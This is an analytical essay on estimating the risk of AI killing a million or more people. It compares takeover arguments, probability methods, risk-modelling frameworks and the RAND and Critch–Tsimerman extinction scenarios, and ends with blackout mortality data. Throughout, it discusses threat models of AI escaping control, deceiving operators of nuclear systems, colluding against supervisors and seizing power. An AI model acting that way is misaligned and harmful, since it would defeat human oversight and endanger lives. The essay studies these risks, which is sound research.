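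In chess, extra material can protect a weaker player, but how much the player needs depends on the time available and how well the opponent understands human mistakes. We can't convert this into the number of soldiers or power stations people would need against an AI system. People would start a real conflict in control of the armies, electricity and data centers, but an AI system could use secrecy, persuasion and new technology, none of which exist in chess.

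Acting in the physical world also takes time. MIRI accepts that a mind ten thousand times faster than ours couldn't develop technology ten thousand times faster, just as a car a hundred times faster wouldn't make grocery shopping a hundred times faster. It expects a superintelligence to reduce the delay by planning very carefully, as the designers of space probes do, and by working with tiny machines or microorganisms, which allow fast experiments. Kraus agrees that the gains could be very large but doubts that they would make the most ambitious inventions easy, especially for a system only moderately superhuman. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects more generally that the book treats understanding the world and acting on it as a single ability.

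Some things are also unpredictable at any level of intelligence. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball, whose uncertainty in position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks. An AI system could avoid plans that depend on such predictions, so this limit would block some routes but not all.

The chess argument is therefore a reasonable basis for a conditional forecast. If an AI system pursues a goal incompatible with human survival, is far more capable than everyone who opposes it, and can act on a large enough scale, then we can expect people to lose even if we can't say how. The overall probability of mass deaths still depends on how likely those conditions are, and experts disagree about all of them. The argument also applies only to loss of control. A blackout caused by faulty software involves no intelligent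 opponent looking for another way to kill people when one fails, so anyone forecasting a million deaths from it needs to explain how the outage would cause them.

### Adding up many unlikely routes

MIRI argues that a superintelligence could attempt several kinds of takeover at once and would need only one to succeed. The same reasoning can apply to AI risks that involve no superintelligence. Someone may consider each route to mass deaths unlikely and still think the total risk is substantial.

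If the routes are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the chance of another, the total is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that one route does not happen. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance that none of them happens, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one does. With ten independent routes at 1% each, the total is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A forecaster could therefore estimate a total risk of roughly 10% while believing that any given route will almost certainly not happen.

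The total depends heavily on the routes being independent. Suppose that all ten require AI to escape human control, which has a 2% chance of happening, and that each then has a 50% chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 1% chance overall, but the total is now only 2%, because in the other 98% of cases none of them can happen. Shared defences have a similar effect. If one safeguard has a 90% chance of blocking all ten routes, and each route has a 10% chance of succeeding when the safeguard fails, the total is 6.5%.

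| How ten routes at 1% each are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 10% |
| Independent | 9.6% |
| One safeguard, 90% likely to work, blocks them all | 6.5% |
| All need the same event, which has a 2% chance | 2.0% |
| All happen together or not at all | 1% |

In the example with the 2% event, the number of routes on the list barely affects the forecast. Once AI has escaped control, at least one route is almost certain to succeed, and this is nearly as likely with five routes as with ten. Nearly all disagreement would then be about whether AI escapes control. This may be why people who worry about takeover spend so much time on that question and so little on causes of death.

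Soares makes the argument in reverse, with a long list of things that must all go right for humanity to survive. For instance, researchers must notice every lethal problem in time, and the organisation that builds the most advanced AI must take warnings seriously. He concedes that these conditions are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their separate chances. In his view, they all depend on how competently humanity deals with AI. He expects humanity to do badly, citing the US government's response to COVID-19, and puts the risk of ruin above 90%. His forecast therefore depends much more on his opinion of human competence than on the length of his list.

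*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes produces a large overestimate of the total. Few people are comfortable giving a probability as low as 0.1%. If the right figure for each of ten routes is 0.1% and a forecaster rounds it up to 1%, the total rises from about 1% to 9.6%. Often a writer mentions that there are many routes without calculating a total, and leaves readers to imagine a large one.

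AI Impacts warns that someone who gives suspiciously similar answers to many gloomy questions may be reporting their general feeling about doom each time. Combining ten such answers would count one feeling ten times. titotal (2026) argues in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* that selection can make this worse. When people rank causes by rough estimates, the causes at the top tend to have estimates that are both very uncertain and too high.

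The routes on such a list must also be able to kill enough people. Finding out which ones can means working out how each would kill and how far it could spread, so the many-routes argument can't replace that work.

### Detailed stories and long lists

*Resources for Part II*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains that the book's extinction story isn't a prediction. Each choice in the story may seem plausible, but after only a few choices the whole sequence is very unlikely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening.

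But people often judge an event to be more likely when it is described in more detail. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which some students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that year that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The typical answer was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the flood caused by an earthquake. This can't be right, because every such flood in California is also a flood in North America. Tversky and Kahneman called the error the conjunction fallacy. The earthquake makes the flood easier to imagine, and people mistake this for a higher probability.

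Professional forecasters made the same error. At a conference in 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though its event was more specific. Someone who reads a vivid account of an AI-designed plague could therefore worry too much about that plague, even if the account includes no new evidence.

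Listing an event's possible causes separately can make it seem more likely. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this with support theory, which proposes that people judge how likely a description is by how much evidence it brings to mind. In one of their experiments, students gave an average probability of 58% that a randomly chosen American death was from natural causes. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their average estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately.

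More than nine in ten American deaths were from natural causes, so the list made the students' estimates more accurate for natural deaths and less accurate for unnatural ones. Listing causes reliably raises the total, but it doesn't always make the estimate more accurate.

This makes it hard to compare surveys. An expert who answers one question about AI killing a million people may forget hospital failures or famine and give too low a number. An expert who rates two dozen risks one at a time, as in the study by Saeri and colleagues, may give numbers that add up to too high a total. Asking similar groups of experts about the same death threshold in both ways would show how large the effect is for AI, but nobody has done this.

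### The dispute over multiplying stages

A forecaster who writes down a pathway can estimate its probability by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Yudkowsky considers this method hopeless. The standard example, in *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, is a forecast the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each, and arrived at about 2% for the nomination. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets implied 75%.

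The multiplication rule itself is correct:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The usual mistake in multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is to estimate each one without assuming that the earlier steps have happened, as Yudkowsky explains in a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016). If a pathway from a cyberattack to mass deaths has six steps, and someone assigns 50% to each, the product is about 1.6%. But if attackers have already caused a long blackout, the country's defences are probably worse than we had thought, and the later failures become more likely. With 50% for the first step and 90% for each of the other five, the product is about 30%.

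Yudkowsky also argues that people avoid probabilities close to 100%, so they can make anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Another common error is to treat an optional step as necessary. For example, a pathway may list only one way in, when an attacker who fails there could try another. Still, one surprising election is weak evidence that multiplying stages usually gives answers that are too low. Silver's 2% might even have been reasonable in August 2015, though his later stages could still have been wrong.

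In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates defends a version of the method and reaches a more reassuring conclusion. If several things must all go wrong, a low probability for any one makes the disaster unlikely. With five stages, each equally likely to have a true probability of 90% or 10%, there are 32 possible combinations. The chance of disaster is below 1% in 26 of them and 59% in the one where every stage is at 90%. The average over all 32 is 3.1%.

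Someone who needs one number should still use the 3.1%, so the calculation doesn't make the risk disappear. But it suggests that research on individual stages could be very valuable, because finding one that AI can't get past would remove most of the risk. The example assumes that the stages are independent, however, and Yudkowsky objects to that assumption. Bates is confident of the general effect only under certain assumptions about the structure of AI risk.

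Much of this dispute depends on which outcome a person treats as normal. Someone who lists six things that must all go wrong for disaster, and gives each a 50% chance, gets a risk of 1.6%, while someone who lists six things that must all go right for survival, with the same odds, gets 98.4%. Silver's method resembles the first list, and Soares's essay resembles the second. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* makes the related point that many people start with a low probability and wait for someone to persuade them to raise it. Since the right starting probability is unclear, we should expect estimates to vary enormously.

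A detailed forecast of one pathway therefore sets a minimum for the total risk, because there may be other pathways, while a forecast of the total sets a maximum for each pathway. If an expert gives AI a 5% chance of killing a million people, no single pathway can be more likely than that. A complete pathway with a probability of 0.2% doesn't refute that estimate, but the expert should be able to give some idea of where the other 4.8 points come from. They might come from other pathways, the chess argument, or an allowance for things nobody has thought of.

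### What an unlikely story is good for

A scenario can be useful even if it will almost certainly never happen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) begins with one that a US government programme sent to insurers. A car bomb spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday morning, with a light wind from the southwest. Nobody expects this exact attack, but the details let insurers work out which buildings and workers would be in the affected area and how much they would have to pay.

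Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI. One team would write detailed disaster scenarios, and a separate team of insurance specialists would estimate how likely and how costly each one is. This could help against the conjunction fallacy, since the people who invented a vivid story wouldn't judge its probability. In the researchers' mathematical model, repeating this process gives better estimates than relying only on past events, provided that writing and assessing scenarios isn't too expensive. They accept that some disasters will remain unimagined.

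Carpenter and colleagues' simplest equation also shows why a probability isn't enough. Insurers calculate total losses from how often disasters happen and how much damage each one does, and they point out that estimating the damage requires some idea of what could go wrong. Someone could conceivably estimate the chance of an AI disaster from general arguments, but would need a mechanism to estimate whether it would kill 500 people or five million.

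### Practical reasons

An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm, or could do harm simply by spreading. An expert who knows a realistic way to kill a million people has an obvious reason not to publish it. At least one participant in online debates about AI takeover has given this reason for staying silent, and also worried about adding such ideas to the text AI models learn from. Nobody has measured how common this motive is.

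Concern about publishing dangerous information can't explain much of the missing detail, because most of what the forecasts leave out is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares devote three chapters of their book to a takeover story that includes a pandemic, and the US government sent insurers its radioactive bomb scenario. A forecaster can leave out how to make a weapon and still discuss how quickly a disease would spread or how long hospitals could manage without electricity.

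Limited expertise is a more plausible explanation. People who train AI models don't usually study epidemics, power grids or food supply, while an epidemiologist may know little about what the next AI models will be able to do. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, the expert who came closest to counting deaths wrote about a formula for kidney function, a subject with a lot of medical evidence. This fits the explanation, but it is only one comment. A proper test would compare the pathways that AI specialists write alone with those they write with doctors or engineers.

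Long surveys leave experts little time to describe mechanisms. An expert who rated all 24 risks in the Delphi study, at five levels of severity and in two scenarios, would have entered 240 percentages in a single round. The 2022 tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15. One superforecaster complained afterwards that so many questions spread the discussion too thinly and that a few central disagreements deserved more attention. This complaint is some evidence that length reduced depth, but no experiment has measured by how much.

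Giving forecasters more time doesn't guarantee better mechanisms. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes the reasons forecasters gave after months in the tournament. Some suggested that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand them over, or might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. These are at least the beginnings of mechanisms, but the essay criticizes the forecasters for having no special evidence or quantitative models to support them.

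Researchers have also offered more ordinary explanations for the shortage of detailed accounts. Writing one takes a long time, it is unclear what anyone would do with it, and a reader with the right background will probably find an obvious mistake, which critics may then use to dismiss the whole concern. These explanations are testimony about motives, without figures to support them, but they describe a clear incentive not to write a detailed account.

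Anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have already seen, has better evidence behind it. In a public survey connected with the tournament, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one version of the question and 1 in 15 million with another, a 750,000-fold difference. The versions differed both in the example probabilities they gave and in whether people answered in percentages or odds, so we can't tell which change mattered more.

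Experts may be less easily swayed, but the tournament's organisers gave them a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The experts' median forecast for extinction from AI was 3%, not far from that figure. Superforecasters had access to the same material and gave 0.38%, so the list can't have determined the answers by itself. The organisers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts on long-term questions. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* warns that the medians from one tournament could then become the obvious guess in the next. A forecaster can adjust a published number up or down without thinking about how people would die, though we can only guess how many do this.

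### What a forecast loses without a mechanism

The same essay makes the strongest case against relying on these probabilities. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining records of small impacts with physics. For human extinction from AI, there are no past cases and no reliable model, so forecasters have only their own judgement to rely on.

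A good record on other questions isn't enough to show whether we should trust that judgement. The essay compares two imaginary forecasters, one who always knows the true probability of an event and another who is just as good but never goes below 1%. The second would greatly overestimate the probability of every very rare disaster. To be 95% sure of seeing the difference in their scores, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. These figures depend on simplified assumptions, but nobody will ever make enough forecasts to detect the difference this way.

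Naming a mechanism makes part of a forecast easier to check, because it adds steps that people can test before anyone dies, which a bare "10%" lacks. If a forecast depends on blackouts lasting for weeks, engineers can examine how long past repairs took and whether spare equipment is available. If it depends on the chess argument, researchers can look for evidence on the argument's premises, such as whether AI systems collude against the people supervising them.

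It is also hard to know when to revise a forecast that names no mechanism. If a new AI model turns out to be much better at finding software flaws, someone whose forecast is mostly about cyberattacks should probably raise it, while someone worried mostly about famine may have no reason to change theirs. Few participants in the tournament changed their minds, even though they were offered money for persuading others. The essay suggests that there was too little evidence to change anyone's mind, but disagreement about which evidence was relevant might have had the same effect.

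The critics are less convincing when they suggest that a forecast without a mechanism can't guide action at all. MIRI's proposal to halt the development of superintelligence would block every route that starts with a superintelligence, including routes nobody has thought of. In the calculation with ten routes, the halt removes their shared cause. But a worldwide ban would impose heavy burdens, and the essay argues that a government imposing them owes the public an explanation that reasonable people can examine. It also concedes that it may be too late to act by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk.

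Dubber and Lazar (2025), who wrote their own scenario of AI attacks on infrastructure, complain that most accounts of losing control of AI are too vague and abstract to guide action. This is a fair criticism for anyone who has to prepare for a disaster in case prevention fails. A government that believed a 10% forecast with no mechanism could decide to slow AI development, but its health ministry wouldn't know whether to stockpile vaccines or fuel for hospital generators.

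## What a complete pathway has to specify

A health ministry deciding between vaccines and generator fuel would need to know what would kill people, how many it could reach and how fast. That requires working out every step between the AI system and the deaths, with evidence for each. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the rest.

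### Nine questions

A complete account of a pathway answers these questions:

1. Who or what starts the harm, and do they intend to kill anyone?
2. What does the AI system have to be able to do, and can any system do it now?
3. How does the system act on the physical world?
4. Which vulnerable system does it damage or exploit?
5. What do people physically die of?
6. How many people does this reach, and for how long?
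7. Why do defences and emergency services fail to stop it?
8. How many of the deaths would have happened without AI?
9. What early sign would support the account, and what would count against it?

When the harm stops depends largely on who, if anyone, intends it. Criminals who lock a hospital's computers usually want money, so they have a reason to unlock the computers once the hospital pays. Attackers who want the patients to die have no such reason, and will look for another way in if the hospital recovers. In an accident, nobody is trying to keep the harm going, so it ends when someone finds and fixes the fault. A writer who doesn't settle which of these is happening can end up describing an accident that continues as if an attacker were sustaining it.

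Claims about capability need a date. Without one, readers can't tell a warning about present systems from a prediction about later ones, and a sceptic may reject the prediction because a present system failed a test. Axios cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that AI systems at the time couldn't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown, among other things. Developers are deliberately improving some of these abilities, such as long-term planning, which is useful for ordinary work, so the finding may not hold for long.

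Even a very capable system needs some way to act, such as through computer networks, robots, or people it advises, pays or deceives. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) calls these "affordances" and assesses them separately from what a system can do and what it knows. An account that omits this step doesn't explain how text on a screen leads to an event in the world. Specifying it often reveals that the pathway depends on a person, such as a technician or a supplier, who might notice something wrong and refuse.

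Chin (2025) points out in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that the harm from a cyberattack depends on its target. The same software flaw might let an intruder into an online shop or a water company, but only the attack on the water company could make a city ill. The account then has to continue to a medical cause of death, such as cholera or starvation. Many accounts stop earlier, at "collapse" or "disruption". One short example from Wisakanto and colleagues goes from advanced reasoning to a software vulnerability, then to disrupted infrastructure, and ends in "societal harm" without describing any deaths.

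A real cause of death may still reach too few people, or end too soon, to kill a million. People also respond to disasters by repairing power lines, rationing food, closing schools during epidemics and asking other countries for help. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat failure to intervene effectively as a separate step between the spread of the harm and a catastrophe for civilisation. (Extinction needs a further step, in which the survivors fail to preserve or rebuild what they need.) Anyone who leaves out the response is assuming that people will do nothing to limit the deaths.

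AI can add deaths by making a disaster more likely or by making it deadlier, and evidence for one may not support the other. If AI lets less skilled people attempt an attack that experts could already carry out, we should expect more attacks, but not necessarily more deaths per attack. AI may also prevent deaths, for example by finding a security flaw before attackers do, and these should be subtracted from the deaths it adds. A complete pathway has to compare deaths with and without AI, because otherwise every death in a war fought with AI software would count as a death caused by AI.

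*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for ways to detect that a dangerous capability is spreading or that someone is preparing to use it. The most useful signs are those we would expect only if the account is right. A rise in cyberattacks fits almost any story about AI risk, so it does little to support a particular one. For a pathway that depends on long blackouts, a better sign would be utilities taking longer each year to restore power after ordinary storms. If a large region lost power for a month and few people died, that would count heavily against the pathway.

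### How likely, and how many deaths

The probability of a pathway is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified version for misuse, which multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. They also tell assessors to consider dependence between the steps and how many opportunities there are for each step to happen. For example, if attackers make a hundred independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

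Suppose, using invented numbers, that over ten years there is an 8% chance of a large AI-assisted attack on a country's power grid. If the attack happens, it has a 5% chance of blacking out most of the country, and such a blackout has a 1% chance of killing a million people. The chance of the blackout is then 0.4%, or 1 in 250, and the chance of a million deaths is 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. A forecaster who gave the first number as the risk of mass deaths would overstate that risk by a factor of 100.

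To find how much risk AI adds, we have to repeat the calculation without AI. If the chance of a similar attack with older tools were 4%, and the later steps stayed the same, the risk of a million deaths would be 1 in 50,000, half the risk with AI.

The death toll needs a formula of its own:

added deaths = people exposed × added death rate × duration

The added death rate is the amount by which the death rate rises above normal. Suppose a country has 100 million people, and 800,000 of them (0.8%) die in a normal year, or about 15,400 a week. A disaster that doubles the death rate nationwide adds another 15,400 deaths a week. After two weeks it has killed about 31,000 people, which would make it one of the worst disasters in the history of most countries but is only 3% of a million. At that rate, it takes about 65 weeks to kill a million people.

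The table shows how the time changes with the number of people exposed and the severity of the disaster, assuming the same normal death rate throughout.

| People exposed | Death rate during the disaster | Added deaths a week | Time to one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Twice normal | 1,540 | 12.5 years |
| 100 million | 1.5 times normal | 7,700 | 2.5 years |
| 100 million | Twice normal | 15,400 | 65 weeks |
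| 100 million | 10 times normal | 138,500 | 7 weeks |
| 8 billion | Twice normal | 1.2 million | 6 days |

Someone who claims that a blackout in this country would kill a million people therefore has to explain why the power stays off for more than a year, or why the death rate rises to many times its normal level. Deaths would also reach a million sooner if the blackout spread to other countries, but then that person has to explain why those countries' grids fail too, and why none of them can send help.

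To kill a tenth of humanity in five years, a global catastrophe would have to cause extra deaths equal to 2% of the world's population each year. The worldwide death rate would be about three and a half times normal for all five years.

The formula assumes a constant death rate, which real disasters rarely have. The frailest people often die first, and some of them would have died within months anyway, so the added rate may fall after the first weeks. It may also rise as fuel and medicine run out. In either case, we can add up the deaths week by week. For an explosion or an epidemic, we can more simply multiply the number of people exposed or infected by the share who die. If a disease infects 200 million people and kills 0.5% of them, a million die, however long it takes.

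The probability and the death toll also depend on each other, because a two-week blackout is much more likely than one lasting 65 weeks. A single pathway therefore has a range of probabilities, fairly high for killing some people and lower for each larger toll.

### Working forwards from an AI system

Researchers haven't agreed on how to build such accounts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides the work into building scenarios and putting numbers on them, and describes quantitative risk modelling for AI as still at an early stage. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, doesn't define them, and there is no consensus on what they are.

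Chin has mapped pathways for six commonly discussed risks, without numbers. Each pathway leads from a hazard (a potential source of harm) to an event and then to a consequence.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | AI model with relevant capabilities | Release of a harmful agent | Mass injury and loss of life |
| Cyberattack | AI model that can attack computer systems | Attack | Compromised infrastructure, disrupted supply chains, more international conflict |
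| Sudden loss of control | Superintelligent AI | AI makes biological weapons and drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AI with general capabilities | AI replaces human workers | People lose autonomy |
| Environmental damage | Data centers that use a lot of energy | Greater use of high-carbon energy | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical conflict | Unstable relations between states | Almost any trigger | Conflict and war |

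Only two of the six consequences explicitly mention death. Chin's flowcharts fill in some of the steps between hazard and consequence, and sometimes include details that the summary omits. In the flowchart for gradual loss of control, people who have lost their jobs to AI can't afford what they need to survive, which at least implies a cause of death. For sudden loss of control, Chin notes that the usual arguments don't specify a physical pathway, so he borrows one from a work of fiction.

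Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI causes it by succeeding or failing at something, and whether the causes form a linear chain or feed back on each other. These distinctions help people choose safeguards, such as customer identity checks where the danger is deliberate misuse.

Each pathway comes with a historical parallel, but several are far too small to support a claim about a million deaths. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion in share value within half an hour, killed nobody. Such parallels are evidence that the early steps can happen. Chin acknowledges that he covers only one scenario for each risk and doesn't estimate probability or severity.

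Nuclear engineers have used probabilistic risk assessment for half a century to estimate how likely chains of failures are. Jackson and colleagues trace its large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. One of its tools, the event tree, starts with an initial failure, such as a reactor losing its cooling water. The tree branches according to whether the emergency pumps start, then whether the operators respond correctly, and so on until each branch ends in a safe shutdown or a damaged core. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that ending. A fault tree works backward from the damaged core to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

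Engineers can do this when they know the parts of a system and roughly how often each one fails. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways nobody listed. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while the system was running.

In their version of the method, assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and affordances, and of the parts of society it could harm. They trace pathways forwards and backwards, and consider harm both from an AI system that is very good at something dangerous and from one that makes mistakes. Test results can then support particular steps. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors could use that figure as partial evidence for the step in which a user gets round the safeguards, but it wouldn't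 help them estimate how many people die afterwards.

Assessors choose from broad bands of likelihood and severity. Most of the likelihood bands cover a tenfold range, and the severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. A disaster that killed a million people would be in the same band as one that killed 40,000, or one that killed nobody but caused $40 billion in damage. The examples given for that band include both the Iraq War and Brexit. The Delphi study had the same problem, because it counted deaths and dollars towards one rating. But assessors using this method also have to write down the pathway behind each score, so a reader can find out whether they meant deaths or financial damage.

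The assessors must record their assumptions, evidence and uncertainties, but they don't have to record what would have happened without the AI system, so AI's added contribution is unknown. When a team still disagrees after discussion, the method uses the highest estimate to avoid underestimating the risk, so the results probably tend to be too high. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that much depends on the assessors' judgement and that estimates for events that have never happened are very hard to validate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure.

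Some researchers prefer Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on others. They can represent several interacting causes, and researchers can update them with new test results. Someone still has to supply a probability for every link, and Jackson and colleagues report that well-calibrated ones are difficult to get from experts. Their review concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons and some forms of loss of control, and leaves out job losses. Slow economic harm would be especially hard to model this way because it may have no single event to start a tree from.

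### Stories sorted by who intends to kill

When scientists warn that AI could cause extinction, people often ask how. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) try to answer them with five stories of omnicide, an event that kills all or almost all humans. They classify scenarios first by whether anyone involved intends to kill and, if so, by whether that is a state, an institution, an individual or small group, or an AI system. A scenario that fits more than one category goes into the first it matches.

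Critch and Tsimerman classify an omnicide as intentional even if the killer intended to kill only some of the victims. If a state attacks one enemy and the war ends up killing nearly everyone, they count it as intentional omnicide by a state. They follow the legal principle that someone who murders one person and kills bystanders in the process has murdered the bystanders too.

In the story where nobody intends to kill, robots become the main workers, consumers and voters. Landowners earn more from solar panels for machines than from crops, so they stop farming, and most people starve within a few years. In the story about states, governments program their drone fleets to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses certain lines. Each response crosses another line, and the fleets keep fighting as the people behind them die. In the story about institutions, a robotics company at war with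 governments vaccinates its own staff and then releases lethal pathogens. In the last story, AI systems that already rule the world build an economy that doesn't need people, then use the living world, including humans, as raw material.

These four stories name an actor and a cause of death, unlike most of the survey comments. The fifth, about individuals, is vaguer. In it, terrorists rehearse a worldwide attack in simulated worlds until they have removed every point of failure, and then carry it out. Critch and Tsimerman don't say what weapon the terrorists use, and the story depends on a simulation that can predict how billions of people and their governments would react.

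Defences are the weakest part of all five stories. The robotics company has a working vaccine, for instance, but the story doesn't explain why nobody copies it during the months in which most of humanity dies, or why isolation doesn't protect more people. Critch and Tsimerman don't give probabilities or discuss solutions. They wanted to show that such events are possible, which doesn't require calculating how likely each one is.

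The stories do include dates, so parts of them are easy to check. In the one about AI systems, companies have started selling AI by late 2026 that is better than people at all essential economic work. As of December 2026, no company sells such a system. The missed date is a reason to trust the story's timing less, but it doesn't refute the pathway, because the same events could still happen later.

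### Starting from extinction

For RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the death of every human and asked what nuclear war, pathogens and climate manipulation would each have to do to cause it. Vermeer, the scientist, explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they were testing the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

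They found no plausible way for a nuclear war to kill everyone. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but even if an AI system could launch them all, that would be too few to hit everyone or contaminate all usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population.

They couldn't rule out extinction by pathogens or determine whether it was likely. Killing everyone would be difficult because a pandemic might miss isolated communities, which an AI system would then have to find and kill. By then it might have lost the people who maintained its power supply and computers.

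RAND's researchers concluded that climate manipulation was a true extinction threat, because someone who manufactured enough of certain heat-trapping gases could make the Earth too hot to live on. But they couldn't see how AI would be instrumental in this. In terms of the nine questions, they had identified a cause of death that could reach everyone, but not clearly what AI would add.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* lists four things that the study found an AI system would need in order to be a true extinction threat:

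- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems through computers
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection

RAND concluded that extinction by any of the three means isn't plausible unless someone intends it, and that even someone who did would have to overcome major obstacles. It also noted that an attacker could combine methods, so each one would need to do less.

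The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that a future AI system would have no reason to limit itself to three methods. It also argues that the system could take control first and then kill people at its own pace. Conquerors rarely need to kill most of a population. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. The same proportion of today's world population would be about a million people. One surrender to an invading army is weak evidence about AI, and Britain endured much heavier bombing without surrendering. Still, the objection identifies a gap in RAND's study, which considered how AI could kill everyone directly but not how it could gain power over them.

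### Why an obstacle to extinction may not prevent a million deaths

Vermeer writes that the team was looking for threats that could cause extinction, not just a global catastrophe, so the study's reassuring results don't apply to smaller disasters. Many of the obstacles it found would protect only the last survivors. Vermeer notes that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. That pathogen would still kill about 8 billion people. To kill a million, a disease would need to kill only one person in 8,000. If it infected 2% of the world's population and killed 1% of those infected, 1.6 million people would die.

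Likewise, the limited number of warheads and the size of the planet make it hard to kill everyone with nuclear weapons, but they wouldn't protect the people in a city that was hit. Whether AI could bring about a launch is a separate question. According to *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the study treats two routes as serious risks: deceiving the people with authority over the weapons, and taking unauthorised control of nuclear systems.

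Most of RAND's four requirements also matter less for a million deaths than for extinction. An epidemic that began with an accident could kill a million people without anyone wanting extinction, or wanting anyone dead. An AI system wouldn't have to manage without human maintainers, because more than 99.9% of people would still be alive to run the power stations. It might still need access to physical systems, though in cases of misuse people would provide that access. Deception would matter mainly where someone could otherwise stop the harm in time.

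But the lower threshold doesn't remove every obstacle. The surviving 99.9% could repair the damage, develop treatments and shut down the systems responsible, all of which would be harder after a near-extinction. A study that began with a million deaths would have to estimate how well the survivors would do these things. It would also have to include causes that RAND had little reason to examine, such as long blackouts and failed harvests, which could kill many people but nowhere near everyone.

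## Failure or sabotage of power, water and other infrastructure

Epidemiologists have counted the deaths after many blackouts, so there is much better evidence for the steps from power loss to deaths than for the earlier steps in this pathway. Forecasters also named cyberattacks and infrastructure errors most often as the likely cause of a serious AI incident. But no blackout has killed anywhere near a million people, so the main question is what would have to be different about one that did.

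### How people die when the power goes out

In February 2021 a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas power grid and left millions of people in the cold. Insurance Journal (2022) breaks down the state's final count of 246 deaths by cause. Hypothermia killed 161 people, most of them aged 60 or older. Another 25 died because an existing illness got worse, for example when they lost dialysis or oxygen treatment. Dangerous roads killed 22, carbon monoxide 19 and fires 10. Carbon monoxide and fires are common causes of death in blackouts because people burn fuel indoors or run generators too close to the house.

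The state identified these deaths from death certificates, surveillance forms and informal reports, according to Svitek (2022). That method can easily miss indirect deaths. BuzzFeed News (2021) instead estimated 702 excess deaths in a single week (range 426 to 978), excluding those due to COVID-19, and found a spike in deaths from cardiovascular disease.

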